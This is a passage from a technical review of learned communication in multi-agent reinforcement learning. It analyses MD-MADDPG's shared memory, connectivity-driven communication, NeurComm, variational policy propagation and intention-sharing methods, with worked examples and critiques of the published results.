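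A memory with two numbers shows how the gates work. Suppose the first agent finds $m = (0.8, -0.4)$ and its read gate is $(0.9, 0.1)$. It reads $(0.72, -0.04)$, which is most of the first number and almost none of the second. Suppose its candidate is $(-0.5, 0.9)$, its input gate $(0.1, 0.8)$ and its forget gate $(0.9, 0.2)$. The new memory is then

$$m' = (0.1 \times -0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.8,\;\; 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times -0.4) = (0.67, 0.64)$$

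The agent has kept most of the first number and replaced most of the second. The next agent finds $(0.67, 0.64)$ in the memory. If its read gate is $(0.2, 0.9)$, it reads about $(0.13, 0.58)$, which is mainly what the first agent just added.

The two write gates are independent, so an agent can add new content without erasing the old. If both gates and the candidate value stayed at 0.9, repeated writing would raise a number in the memory towards 8.1.

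The agents take turns in the same order at every step, and their actions take effect together after the last one has written. With two agents, the second reads a message based on the first's current observation, while the first reads one based on the second's observation from the previous step. In a larger team, a message also fades as other agents write to the memory. If there are six agents and every forget gate is 0.8, four agents write between the first agent's turn and the sixth's, so $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the first agent's contribution is left when the sixth reads.

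### Training on stored messages

Each agent has a MADDPG critic, which does not receive the memory. Training follows MADDPG's steps, with the messages added:

1. The algorithm resets the memory at the start of each episode.
2. At each time step, the agents take turns to read, write and choose an action. The algorithm records $m_i$, the memory content that agent $i$ found.
3. A replay buffer stores the joint transition together with all the recorded messages $(m_1, \dots, m_N)$.
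4. After every 100 new transitions, each agent draws its own batch of 1,024 from this buffer. It updates its critic and then its actor, which now takes both $o_i$ and the stored $m_i$ as input.

All agents in MD-MADDPG sample from the same replay buffer, although the 2022 survey of communication methods lists it among methods in which each agent keeps its own copy of everyone's experience.

The buffer holds a million transitions, and the agents go through one round of updates per 100 transitions, so the oldest messages in a full buffer came from agents that had since gone through 10,000 rounds. In every task except Waterworld, training lasted 60,000 episodes of 100 steps, or 6 million steps in all, and the buffer covered the latest 10,000 episodes. Waterworld had 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so its buffer covered the latest 1,000.

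Old messages cause a problem that MADDPG does not have. Suppose two robots must go to different landmarks, and the first writes $+1$ when heading left and $-1$ when heading right. Later in training, its writing weights change and the code flips. If half the buffer dates from before the flip, $+1$ means "partner heading left" in half the second robot's samples and "partner heading right" in the other half. Averaged over the buffer, the message doesn't indicate the partner's direction, even though the current code is perfectly reliable. The second robot would start to favour the new code only once more than half the buffer was new, after about 5,000 episodes. The critic avoids this problem because it receives what both robots saw and did.

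A training-stage fingerprint might help the reader tell the two codes apart, but MD-MADDPG does not use one. Another remedy would be to recompute old messages with the current writing weights, but this is hard because the memory builds up over an episode. Its content at step 50 depends on everything the agents wrote in the first 49 steps, and the buffer supplies single steps in random order.

The printed algorithm also computes the critic's target oddly. MADDPG uses the actions each agent would take after seeing its next observation. The MD-MADDPG pseudocode instead computes the "next" actions from the current observations and messages, and its buffer does not store the next messages. For a robot one step short of its landmark, the target would then estimate the value of being at the landmark as if the robot kept driving. This may be a slip in the notation, since the text describes these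 as the next actions of all agents. The same line appears in Pesce's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Communicate in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers the method again.

### What trains the writer

A useful message has to help the agent that reads it. Suppose the first agent writes $m'$ and the second reads it in the same time step. The message can then affect the critic's value $Q$ through both agents' actions:

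$$\frac{dQ}{dm'} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_1}\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial m'} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_2}\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial m'}$$

The second term credits the writer for improving its partner's action. The printed actor update omits this term because, as in MADDPG, it takes the second agent's action from the buffer as a fixed value. The writing weights change only because $m'$ is also an input to the writer's own action.

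MD-MADDPG therefore has neither DIAL's direct feedback from receiver to sender nor RIAL's trial-and-error learning of messages. At one point the thesis describes the critic as also receiving the memory content, which could let it credit an agent for what it wrote, but the equations in both texts give the critic only observations and actions.

In an extreme case, one agent sees the target but cannot affect the reward through its own action. The printed update rule would not train that agent to write anything useful to the shared memory. The rule also doesn't train an agent to store information for its own later use, because each update treats the stored memory as a fixed input and looks at a single time step.

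Communication can still emerge because the reader adapts to the writer. An agent's message depends on its observations, and a partner can learn to decode even an arbitrary mixture of observed features if the mixture stays fairly stable. The writer also uses its own message to choose its action, so training may add information to the message that helps with that choice, and this could let the partner predict the action.

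### Six tasks for two agents

Pesce and Montana compared methods on six tasks in a two-dimensional world, each with two agents:

- **Navigation:** the agents must each occupy a landmark without colliding, and they see all the landmarks and each other.
- **Limited vision:** the same task, but the agents see only a small area around themselves.
- **Synchronous:** the agents must occupy the two landmarks at exactly the same time.
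- **Sequential:** they must occupy the landmarks one after the other, and lose reward if they do so together.
- **Swapping:** they must reach the landmarks together, then swap places.
- **Waterworld:** agents with limited vision must catch food, which takes both of them at once, and avoid poison.

The experiments compared MD-MADDPG with four other methods. In ordinary MADDPG, agents do not communicate after training. In its "meta-agent" version, each actor receives every agent's current observation during and after training. CommNet averages the agents' internal activations and feeds the result into each agent's next layer. In MAAC, agents do not communicate after training either, but their critics learn which of the other agents' information to weigh most heavily. MAAC cannot handle Waterworld's continuous actions. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 test episodes.

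| Task | MADDPG | All observations shared | CommNet | MAAC | MD-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −2.30 | −2.29 | −2.70 | −4.72 | −2.27 |
| Limited vision | −2.62 | −2.67 | −2.78 | −3.17 | −2.68 |
| Synchronous | 75.8 | 192.9 | 188.0 | 161.4 | 92.9 |
| Sequential | 126.0 | 117.5 | 131.7 | 90.1 | 130.2 |
| Swapping | 125.6 | 87.0 | 109.6 | 75.7 | 129.6 |
| Waterworld | 262.3 | 99.3 | 139.3 | – | 504.0 |

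In the first two tasks, MD-MADDPG and MADDPG did about equally well, which Pesce and Montana expected because agents can solve those tasks without communicating. In the sequential and swapping tasks, MD-MADDPG's reward was only about 3% higher than MADDPG's, and CommNet did slightly better in the sequential one. The agents' average distance differed more between MD-MADDPG and MADDPG, at 99 versus 260 in the sequential task and 53 versus 77 in the swapping task. But MAAC agents, which send no messages, averaged 101 in the sequential task, so a short distance there does not require communication.

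MD-MADDPG had a large lead only in Waterworld, where its agents caught 26.3 pieces of food per episode against MADDPG's 13.9 and touched slightly less poison. They also did far better than agents that shared all their current observations. A shared memory can add what the agents saw earlier and some hint of what a partner has just decided. Remembering where the food was could help an agent with limited vision even if it worked alone. Pesce and Montana did not test agents with private memories of the same size, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from communicating and how much from remembering.

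Sharing all observations worked best in the synchronous task, at 193 against 93 for MD-MADDPG. Pesce and Montana conclude that pooling what the agents see is enough to coordinate their arrival. They also note that MD-MADDPG agents spent the fewest steps with only one landmark occupied.

### Damaging the memory

Pesce and Montana tested how much the messages mattered by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the memory when they evaluated trained agents. They also tried MD-MADDPG without its context vector, without reading and without writing.

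| Task | MADDPG | Full MD-MADDPG | Noise in memory | No context vector | No reading | No writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −2.30 | −2.27 | −2.28 | −2.28 | −35.1 | −9.0 |
| Limited vision | −2.62 | −2.68 | −2.68 | −2.68 | −5.4 | −5.9 |
| Synchronous | 75.8 | 92.9 | 187.2 | 189.8 | −16.5 | −16.0 |
| Sequential | 126.0 | 130.2 | 124.7 | 113.3 | −13.6 | −13.9 |
| Swapping | 125.6 | 129.6 | 124.9 | 75.8 | −15.5 | −12.5 |
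| Waterworld | 262.3 | 504.0 | 24.1 | 31.3 | −1.5 | 22.0 |

The effect of noise varied widely between tasks, though Pesce and Montana describe it as a general worsening. The reward barely changed in four tasks, but in the swapping task the average distance more than doubled, from 53 to 112.

In Waterworld, noise in the memory cut the reward from 504 to 24, so the trained agents clearly depended on the memory. The drop overstates the benefit of communication, however, because MADDPG agents scored 262 with no memory. The actor was trained on meaningful memory contents, so noise probably disrupted its choice of action as well as blocking its partner's messages. A fairer test would substitute real messages from a different episode, which would resemble the actor's training inputs but carry no information about its partner.

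In the synchronous task, noise doubled the reward, but it is hard to say why because the rewards do not match the other measurements. With noise, the agents occupied both landmarks together about as often as without it (33 times per episode against 32), but they occupied only one landmark about six times as often (103 against 18), which the task penalises. CommNet agents earned a reward of 188 with fewer than four simultaneous occupations. A high reward in this task is therefore weak evidence of synchronised behaviour, both for MD-MADDPG and for the methods that beat it.

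Removing the context vector had equally mixed effects. Pesce and Montana conclude that it matters more as a task demands more communication, and they explain the synchronous result by the existence of good strategies that need no explicit messages. But the context vector is just a linear function of the features $e_i$, which the read gate receives anyway. Splitting the gate's weights into the parts that multiply $e_i$, $h_i$ and $m$ gives

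$$W_e e_i + W_h h_i + W_m m = \left(W_e + W_h W_i^h\right) e_i + W_m m$$

A gate without the context vector can produce exactly the same output by using the combined weights in brackets, so the two versions can represent the same policies. Any difference between their results must come from training, either because the extra layer changes the size and direction of the updates or because separate runs vary by chance. In Waterworld, one version scored 504 and the other 31, with MADDPG in between. If much of that gap is due to chance, much of MD-MADDPG's lead could be too.

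MD-MADDPG agents without reading or writing failed at every task. In plain navigation, where communication is unnecessary, removing reading lowered the reward from −2.27 to −35.1, yet MADDPG agents, which also cannot read or write, earned −2.30. Removing these parts evidently harmed the agents in some way beyond preventing communication, so this test cannot measure the value of communication.

### Other training runs and larger teams

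The standard deviation that Pesce and Montana report with each average measures how much the reward varied between test episodes. In Waterworld it was 104 for MD-MADDPG and 141 for MADDPG. With 1,000 episodes, each average has a standard error of only 3 or 4, so the trained MD-MADDPG team was clearly better than the trained MADDPG team. Training both methods again could still give a different ranking. In the swapping task, the lead of 4 points is less than two standard errors, so it is unclear which was better even of the two teams tested.

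Retraining MD-MADDPG with different random seeds on the swapping and sequential tasks produced no statistically significant difference between the runs (p = 0.13 and p = 0.84). This does not prove that the seed makes no difference, especially with a significance threshold as strict as 0.001. The check also left out the other methods and the two tasks with the most erratic results, Waterworld and the synchronous task. In a further test on the swapping task, a memory of 200 numbers worked best among the sizes tried.

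For the first two tasks, they also trained teams of three to six agents, with as many landmarks as agents.

| Agents | Navigation: MADDPG | Navigation: MD-MADDPG | Limited vision: MADDPG | Limited vision: MD-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.02 | −3.75 | −4.66 | −4.97 |
| 4 | −6.86 | −6.12 | −8.11 | −8.17 |
| 5 | −11.46 | −11.44 | −16.33 | −15.29 |
| 6 | −18.23 | −18.08 | −18.69 | −39.83 |

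With full vision, MD-MADDPG had the best reward of all five methods at every team size, but its lead was very small with five or six agents. With limited vision, where communication should help most, it led only with five agents. With six agents, it came last by a wide margin, while the other four methods scored between −17 and −21. Its agents had the fewest collisions, but they were also more than twice as far from the landmarks as any other team, which suggests that they mostly avoided the landmarks they were supposed to reach. Pesce and Montana write that larger teams caused no convergence difficulties, and do not discuss this result. The title of the October 2019 revision, *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-driven Communication*, limits the claim to small teams.

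None of these experiments measured non-stationarity. Pesce and Montana present it as one of the main difficulties of learning together, but they tested agents after training, when their policies no longer changed. A higher reward could mean that the memory helped agents keep up with each other during training, or only that it gave them useful information afterwards. The memory also gives agents something new to keep up with during training, because when one agent changes how it writes to the memory, the meaning of what its partners read changes too.

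### What the agents wrote

Pesce and Montana also examined what the agents wrote to the memory. They reduced each agent's 200 numbers to three *principal components*, the combinations that vary the most, and followed these over an episode. The three components captured more than 80% of the variation. In the sequential task, one agent's values tended to be high while the other's were low. In Waterworld, peaks seemed to follow each catch, when the agents had to agree on a new target. Values usually fell once a task was complete.

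Pesce and Montana interpret high values as heavy use of the memory, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping it would turn every peak into a trough without changing the messages. The link with the phases of the task is more solid, but it does not prove that the agents were communicating. An agent's messages depend on what it sees, so they would follow the phases of the task even if its partner ignored them.

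The 2019 paper leaves the effect of the writing order in larger teams to future work. It suggests letting only a relevant subset of agents write at a time, or having one agent schedule access to the memory. In the thesis, Pesce writes that a single memory becomes harder to use as the team grows, and that training and execution take longer because the agents must wait for their turn. If one turn takes 2 milliseconds, six agents need 12 milliseconds before any can move.

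### From a memory to a network

Pesce and Montana's next method, presented in *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination through Connectivity-driven Communication* (2020), has no central memory. It treats the agents as nodes in a graph and learns how strongly to connect each pair at each moment. For every pair of agents $u$ and $v$, one neural network turns their two observations into a message $c_{uv}$, and another turns the message into a connection strength $s_{uv}$ between 0 and 1.

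To decide how much weight each message gets, the method, called connectivity-driven communication (CDC), borrows from the physics of heat. Imagine warming one agent and watching the heat spread along the connections. Let $S$ be the table of connection strengths and $D$ a diagonal table with each agent's total strength. The amount of heat that has passed between each pair after time $p$ is

$$H(p) = \exp\left(-p\, \hat{L}\right), \qquad \hat{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - S)\,D^{-1/2}$$

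For each pair, the method finds the time at which one more step changes this amount by less than 5% and uses the amount at that time as the weight $H_{uv}$. Agent $u$ then chooses its action from the weighted sum $\sum_v H_{uv} c_{uv}$.

Take three agents in a chain, where A and C each have an equally strong connection to B and almost none to each other. The formula gives

$$H_{AB}(p) = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{4}\left(1 - e^{-2p}\right), \qquad H_{AC}(p) = \frac14\left(1 - e^{-p}\right)^2$$

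With time in whole units, the first settles at $p = 2$ and the second at $p = 4$, which gives weights of 0.35 and 0.24. A therefore gives considerable weight to its message with C, because heat can reach C through B. A rule based only on direct connections would have left that message out.

CDC avoids several of MD-MADDPG's problems. All the messages form at once, so no agent waits for a turn. The replay buffer stores observations, actions and rewards but no messages, so it can't hold out-of-date ones. Each update recomputes the messages with recent networks, including those for the next time step. The networks that produce messages also learn from what the receiving agent does with them, because the gradient of that agent's action runs back through the messages and their weights.

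In exchange, agents need much more information from each other. A message between two agents depends on both agents' observations, and the heat calculation needs the strength of every connection, which for ten agents means 45 pairs at every time step. Pesce and Montana nevertheless write that each agent uses only its own information after training.

Pesce and Montana tested CDC on four navigation tasks, with five training runs per method. The most striking result came from a task in which agents had to form a regular polygon around a landmark but could see only the landmark, not each other. With ten agents, CDC succeeded in 99% of test episodes, CommNet in 4%, and MADDPG in none. In a similar task, where ten agents had to line up between two landmarks, CDC succeeded in 91% of episodes and MAAC in 76%.

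The lead was smaller in other tasks. In one, two leaders see a moving landmark and must guide teammates that see only their own position. The thesis adds a comparison with a method in which agents send each other their intended actions. With eight agents, CDC teams caught 0.35 landmarks per episode and the intention-sharing teams caught 0.34.

Since all CDC agents share one set of weights, a team can change size after training. When agents trained in teams of four on the leader task were put in teams of three to eight, the farthest member was 1.06 to 1.13 units from the landmark. For independent learners trained in the same way, this distance rose with each added agent, from 2.34 units to 6.49.

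On the polygon task with four agents, Pesce and Montana also replaced the heat calculation with simpler rules. Averaging all agents' observations worked worst, averaging those of the two nearest neighbours was better, and the full method was best. CDC's critic, an LSTM that goes through the agents one by one, also did better than a feed-forward critic. Pesce and Montana did not test CDC with stored messages, so it is unclear how much recomputing the messages helped.

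### Both methods on a drone task

The CDC experiments did not include MD-MADDPG, but Pesce later compared the two methods in a drone simulator, again with five training runs per method. Each drone has to reach its own target without hitting the others. At every step it loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target, and it loses 50 for a collision. The six versions of the task differ in the wind, the battery charge, the drones' range of vision and whether the targets move.

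| Conditions | Reward: MADDPG | Reward: MD-MADDPG | Reward: CDC | Targets reached: MADDPG | Targets reached: MD-MADDPG | Targets reached: CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −93.6 | −110.3 | −111.1 | 1.38 | 1.78 | 1.91 |
| Limited vision | −110.2 | −101.9 | −99.7 | 0.99 | 1.56 | 2.34 |
| Strong wind | −110.3 | −122.4 | −106.0 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 2.49 |
| Low battery | −108.6 | −122.9 | −109.3 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
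| Moving targets | −103.8 | −120.6 | −94.5 | 1.04 | 1.45 | 2.22 |
| All difficulties | −134.7 | −142.9 | −129.1 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.41 |

MD-MADDPG earned less reward than MADDPG in five of the six versions of the task, but reached more targets in five of them. The two rankings can differ because the reward also counts collisions, and because a drone receives no further penalty once its battery is empty, even if it never reached a target. MD-MADDPG earned more reward than MADDPG only when vision was limited, where a drone can learn from messages about things it cannot see. CDC reached more targets than MD-MADDPG in all six versions and earned more reward in five. The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between episodes, with standard deviations mostly between 60 and 120. Of the nine methods compared, MAAC had the highest average reward in four of the six versions, although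 its drones send no messages after training.

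## Sending observations, policies and intended actions, from 2019

Agents in MD-MADDPG and CDC learn what their messages mean. Many other methods fix the content in advance, so that each agent sends its observations, its current policy or its intended actions. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* presents communication as a remedy for both partial observability and non-stationarity, but how much a message helps with either depends on its content.

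Suppose once more that an agent in the coordination game (10 if both play A, 6 if both play B) has learned to play A, and its partner's probability of A then drops from 0.9 to 0.2. If the agent already knows how to use each kind of message, its average reward is:

| What the partner sends | Before the change | Just after the change |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | 9 | 2 |
| Its action probabilities | 9 | 4.8 |
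| The action it is about to take | 9.6 | 6.8 |

Both agents already know the game's only state, so receiving the partner's observation adds nothing, and the agent keeps playing A until it relearns. If the partner sends its action probabilities, the agent can switch to B at once. If the partner sends the action it intends to take, the agent can match it every time, provided the partner does what it announced.

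### When sharing observations early does harm

Even an accurate observation can do harm if it arrives too early in learning. Naghizadeh, Gorlatova and colleagues, in *Hurts to Be Too Early*, analyse two agents in a world with two states. The agents earn 1 if both choose the action that fits the current state, and nothing otherwise. An informed agent always sees the true state, while its partner sees it correctly with probability $\beta$. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the informed agent chooses the action that fits what it sees, and $p_2$ the same probability for its partner. The expected reward is

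$$p_1\left[\beta p_2 + (1-\beta)(1-p_2)\right]$$

The last term covers cases where the partner sees the wrong state, responds wrongly to it, and ends up with the right action. If the informed agent sends its observation and the partner uses it instead of its own, $\beta$ becomes 1 and the reward changes by $p_1(1-\beta)(2p_2-1)$, which is negative whenever $p_2$ is below one half.

When $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the agents earn an average reward of 0.276 without communication and 0.24 with it. Once the partner has improved to $p_2 = 0.8$, communication raises their average reward from 0.372 to 0.48.

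Early sharing speeds up the partner's learning but at first slows the informed agent's. Both use REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. With the true observation, the partner no longer credits actions to the wrong state. Its average update is proportional to $2\beta - 1$, so in the example it learns 2.5 times as fast. The informed agent's average update is proportional to the probability that its partner acts correctly. That probability falls from 0.46 to 0.40, so the informed agent learns 13% more slowly until its partner improves.

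Naghizadeh and colleagues simulated 20 episodes of ten steps and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. When the partner started with a tendency towards the right actions, sharing improved both agents' learning and their reward. When the partner started with the opposite tendency and the agents gave little weight to future rewards (a discount factor of 0.2), sharing lowered their total discounted reward, even though both agents ended up with better policies. Patient agents should share from the start, because the faster learning eventually makes up for the early losses. Naghizadeh and colleagues suggest that impatient agents wait to share until the policies change only slowly between updates.

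The harm depends on the partner feeding the message into the same policy it used for its own observation, so that any wrong response it has learned carries over. A network that receives the message as a separate input could learn a new response to it, but it would also have more to learn. In Tan's experiments, sharing sightings gave the hunters many more states to learn about.

A more selective approach is to send what was unexpected. In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution* (2025), each agent predicts its next observation and sends an encoding of how the actual observation differs, along with an ordinary learned message. In simulated warehouses, this helped robots adapt when their surroundings changed during training or differed from those they had trained in. A partner's new behaviour could also make the prediction wrong, but the difference alone would not show whether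 the partner or the warehouse had changed.

### Adding policies to the message

Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, had agents send information about their policies directly. Their method, NeurComm, is meant for networks of agents, such as traffic lights, that can communicate only with their neighbours. At time $t$, agent $i$ sends three things:

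- its current state, $s_{i,t}$
- its *policy fingerprint*, $\pi_{i,t-1}$, which lists the probabilities it gave to each action at the previous step
- its *belief*, $h_{i,t-1}$, which is the memory of its recurrent network

The last two are one step old because the agents communicate before they decide. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ stands for agent $i$'s neighbours, the agent updates its own belief by

$$h_{i,t} = g_i\left(h_{i,t-1},\; e_i^s(s_{i,t}, s_{\mathcal{N}_i,t}),\; e_i^p(\pi_{\mathcal{N}_i,t-1}),\; e_i^h(h_{\mathcal{N}_i,t-1})\right)$$

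and chooses its action from the result. The functions $e_i$ and $g_i$ are neural networks. NeurComm joins the encoded inputs end to end, whereas CommNet averages the messages and DIAL adds the encoded inputs together, which can lose information.

Information in the agents' beliefs spreads across the network one link at a time. On a 5 by 5 grid of traffic lights, opposite corners are eight links apart, so information about conditions at one corner reaches the other seven steps late. With one step every five seconds, the delay is 35 seconds.

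The networks that write the messages learn from the receivers' errors, as in DIAL. Each agent trains on fresh batches of 60 or 120 steps instead of a replay buffer, so the messages it learns from are never far out of date. Chu and colleagues also tried discounting rewards by distance, so that a reward $d$ links away is multiplied by $\alpha^d$. This helped agents that did not communicate, because distant rewards were hard to predict from local information. NeurComm performed best without the discount.

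### Traffic lights and platoons

Two of the tests involved traffic lights, 25 on an artificial grid and 28 in a model of Monaco. The lights lost reward in proportion to the queues at their intersections. In the other two tests, eight cars in a line had to keep 20 metres apart and settle at 15 metres per second. In one, the first car started too far behind and had to catch up, and in the other, all eight started too fast and had to slow down. The table gives average rewards over 50 test episodes for NeurComm and four of the five methods it was compared with.

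| Task | NeurComm | CommNet | DIAL | Policy fingerprints only | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | −136.1 | −165.1 | −214.4 | −155.9 | −160.2 |
| Monaco | −226.3 | −263.0 | −339.4 | −359.4 | −369.7 |
| Platoon, catching up | −94.6 | −95.6 | −246.4 | −57.8 | −261.7 |
| Platoon, slowing down | −934.7 | −950.8 | −1112 | −697.9 | −2209 |

NeurComm was best at controlling traffic. In the platoons, agents that received only their neighbours' fingerprints did better than NeurComm agents, which received the same fingerprints along with other information. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in easy tasks that need quick reactions. The larger input may also have been harder to learn from. When slowing down, the platoon crashed in 8 of 50 episodes with fingerprints alone, 13 with NeurComm and all 50 with independent agents. The difference between 8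 and 13 could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the last two columns is the most direct test of sending policies. Fingerprints improved the reward by about 3% in each traffic task and by much more in the platoons. In a separate test of NeurComm's own design, adding fingerprints and concatenating inputs each improved learning in some tasks, and their benefits added up.

Compared with independent agents, NeurComm reduced the average queue in Monaco from 1.93 vehicles to 1.27 but increased the average delay per trip from 295 seconds to 569. The agents had learned to keep cars off the rest of the network by holding them on short entry roads, where a queue carried only a small penalty. On the artificial grid, NeurComm reduced both queues and delays.

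### What a fingerprint leaves out

Chu and colleagues trace the idea of sending policies to Foerster and colleagues' work on replay, but the fingerprint used there recorded only how far training had gone. A policy fingerprint describes behaviour, so it can be useful to an agent even when its partner is one it has never trained with. In the coordination game, an agent could learn to play A whenever the partner's probability of playing A is above 3/8, and this rule would work at any stage of training.

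Policy fingerprints might also make old data safer to reuse. A stored round labelled with the partner's probability of choosing A, say 0.9, is still a correct example of how to play against a partner with that policy, even if the partner's policy has since changed. NeurComm uses no replay buffer, so it does not test this.

The coordination game has only one state, so the fingerprint is the partner's entire policy. In a larger task, it gives only the partner's action probabilities in one state. For example, a traffic light may send its neighbour the fingerprint from five seconds ago, when its policy gave the north–south road a green light with probability 0.9. This doesn't show what the light will do when a queue builds up on the east road, and two lights with very different policies could send the same fingerprint. Chu and colleagues note that once agents communicate, the remaining non-stationarity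 comes mainly from uncertainty about each other's future actions.

### Settling on a joint plan

Neighbours can also settle on their actions together before anyone acts. Qu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each agent's reward depends only on the state, its own action and its neighbours' actions. They add a bonus for keeping the policy random, and prove that the best joint policy then has a simple form. When neighbours affect each other in pairs, it is

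$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_i \psi_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j)\right)$$

where the second sum covers pairs of neighbours, the $\psi$ functions score single actions and pairs of actions, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this a Markov random field. For 25 traffic lights with five settings each, a full table of joint actions would need about $3 \times 10^{17}$ entries for each state. On a 5 by 5 grid there are 40 pairs of neighbours, so scores for single actions and pairs take only 1,125.

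It is still hard to draw a joint action from this distribution, so each agent keeps its own approximate policy $q_i$ and repeatedly adjusts it to its neighbours' policies. In the coordination game, the pair score is simply the payoff. If the partner plays A with probability $q_j$, the update is

$$\log\frac{q_i(A)}{q_i(B)} = 10 q_j - 6(1-q_j) = 16 q_j - 6$$

If both agents start at 0.5, one exchange takes them to 0.88 and a second to more than 0.999, so they agree on A. If both start at 0.3, they agree on B. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the result depends on when they update. When they update at the same time, each adopts the other's preference, and they keep swapping forever. When they take turns, the first to update adopts the other's preference, and they agree.

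Variational policy propagation replaces this fixed formula with neural networks that learn what to send and how to respond. The networks could learn to avoid the endless swapping, but their messages need not represent action probabilities. Qu and colleagues found that two rounds of messages were enough in most tasks. The method uses a replay buffer but, unlike MADDPG, recomputes all the agents' actions from their current policies when it updates the actors.

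In tests with five training runs per method, variational policy propagation had its largest lead in big networks. Scores in the traffic-light tests were average travel times with a minus sign, so higher was better. With 100 traffic lights, it scored −465 and DGN, which passes messages about states, scored −1,210. With 1,225 lights, it scored −569 and the runner-up scored about −4,660. NeurComm was among the better methods on a map of Manhattan but fell far behind in a navigation task with 100 agents.

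### Sending an imagined future

The messages in variational policy propagation concern only the current step. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to send plans that reach further ahead, much as a driver uses a turn signal. In their method, Intention Sharing, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It receives the messages that all agents wrote at the previous step, $m_{t-1}$, and chooses its action $a_t^i$ from these and its observation $o_t^i$.
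2. One network predicts what the other agents will do, $\hat a_t^{-i}$. Another predicts how the observation will change:

$$\hat o_{t+1}^i = o_t^i + f_o^i(o_t^i, a_t^i, \hat a_t^{-i})$$

3. The agent applies its own policy to the predicted observation to see what it would do next. It repeats this until it has an *imagined trajectory* of $H$ steps, including the real current one. $H$ was 5 in the main experiments.
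4. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input, compares the received messages with each imagined step $\tau_h$. If $q$ is a summary of the messages and $k_h$ a summary of step $h$, the new message is

$$m_t^i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h W_V \tau_h, \qquad w_h = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_h/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $W_V$ is a table of learned weights and $d$ is the length of $k_h$. The message has only three or five numbers, and the other agents receive it at the next time step.

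Kim and colleagues built this on MADDPG, with a replay buffer of 200,000 transitions. They train the attention module on how its messages affect every agent's policy, so a sender gets credit for helping its partners. MD-MADDPG's update, as printed, does not include this credit. The agents train the two prediction networks on the same data, so what these networks have to predict also keeps changing.

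The tests used three kinds of task, with two to four agents and ten training runs per method. In predator-prey, agents had to catch nine stationary prey. In navigation, each of three agents had its own landmark, and the agents were large enough to collide easily. In the traffic junction, cars could see each other's positions but not their routes. Intention Sharing had the best learning curves in all six versions of these tasks.

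The agents could already see each other in these tasks, so they had little to gain from sharing observations. Agents that sent their last observation and action did about as well as MADDPG agents, which sent nothing. Three methods with learned messages generally did better than MADDPG. They lost that advantage in the version with four predators, where it took two predators at once to catch a prey, but Intention Sharing still did better than MADDPG there.

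An agent might also benefit from its own forecast without sharing it, so Kim and colleagues gave MADDPG agents their own imagined trajectories as an extra input, with no communication. Intention Sharing still did better than these agents with two and with three predators. This is the best evidence that sending the plans mattered, though it covers only the two easier versions of one task.

Another test replaced the attention module with a plain average of the imagined steps. With four predators, this version learned faster than MADDPG but ended with about the same result. At the traffic junction, averaging helped, but less than attention. Imagined trajectories of three, five and seven steps all beat the other methods in the end, though training was slower with seven.

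The learned weights give some idea of what the agents sent. When three predators could see everything, the current step got 33% of the weight, the last imagined step got 20%, and the steps in between got less. When the predators could see only nearby partners, weight moved from the last step to the step right after the current one. Kim and colleagues explain that observations matter more when vision is limited.

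Wu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation*, draw each robot's intention on an overhead map that the other robots receive along with their camera images, so the robots do not need to learn a code for describing places.

### Plans that change on hearing the others

In one of Kim and colleagues' predator-prey episodes, two agents started in the same place and both planned to go left. After they exchanged messages, one kept its plan and the other turned towards the centre. The agents coordinated because only one of them changed its announced plan.

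Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* that sharing intentions can fail when both agents change their plans in response. For example, two agents reach a crossroads and each announces that it will wait. Each then hears that the other will wait, decides to go, and they collide. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch between announced and actual actions "message deceiving", although both agents intended to wait when they sent their messages.

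Agent 1 announces $\tilde u_1 = \pi(o_1)$ but then takes the action $u_1 = \pi(o_1, \tilde u_2)$, which also depends on what agent 2 announced. Agent 2 does the same. Changing the action can be harmless, as in the predator example, but it does harm when the final pair of actions is worth less than the announced pair. This happens at the crossroads, where both cars would at least have been safe if they had waited as announced.

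Announcing intended actions can also make learning harder. If an agent announces "wait" and then waits in some rounds but drives in others, the receiver has to learn how that agent reacts to messages, and this reaction changes as the agent learns.

### Letting one agent decide first

The proposed remedy is to send intentions in only one direction. A leader chooses its action without hearing the follower's plan, announces the action and keeps to it. The follower can then rely on the announcement even if the leader's policy has just changed. In the coordination game, the follower copies the leader, so the agents always match. In small games of this kind, with agents exploring at random, agents reliably found the best solution when sharing was one-way. Agents that shared nothing or shared in both directions had unstable results and failed to find it.

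With more than two agents, somebody has to decide who leads whom. An attention module estimates how much each agent depends on each of the others, and the agent that the others depend on most becomes a leader. Suppose the estimates are:

| | Depends on agent 1 | Depends on agent 2 | Depends on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| **Agent 3** | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

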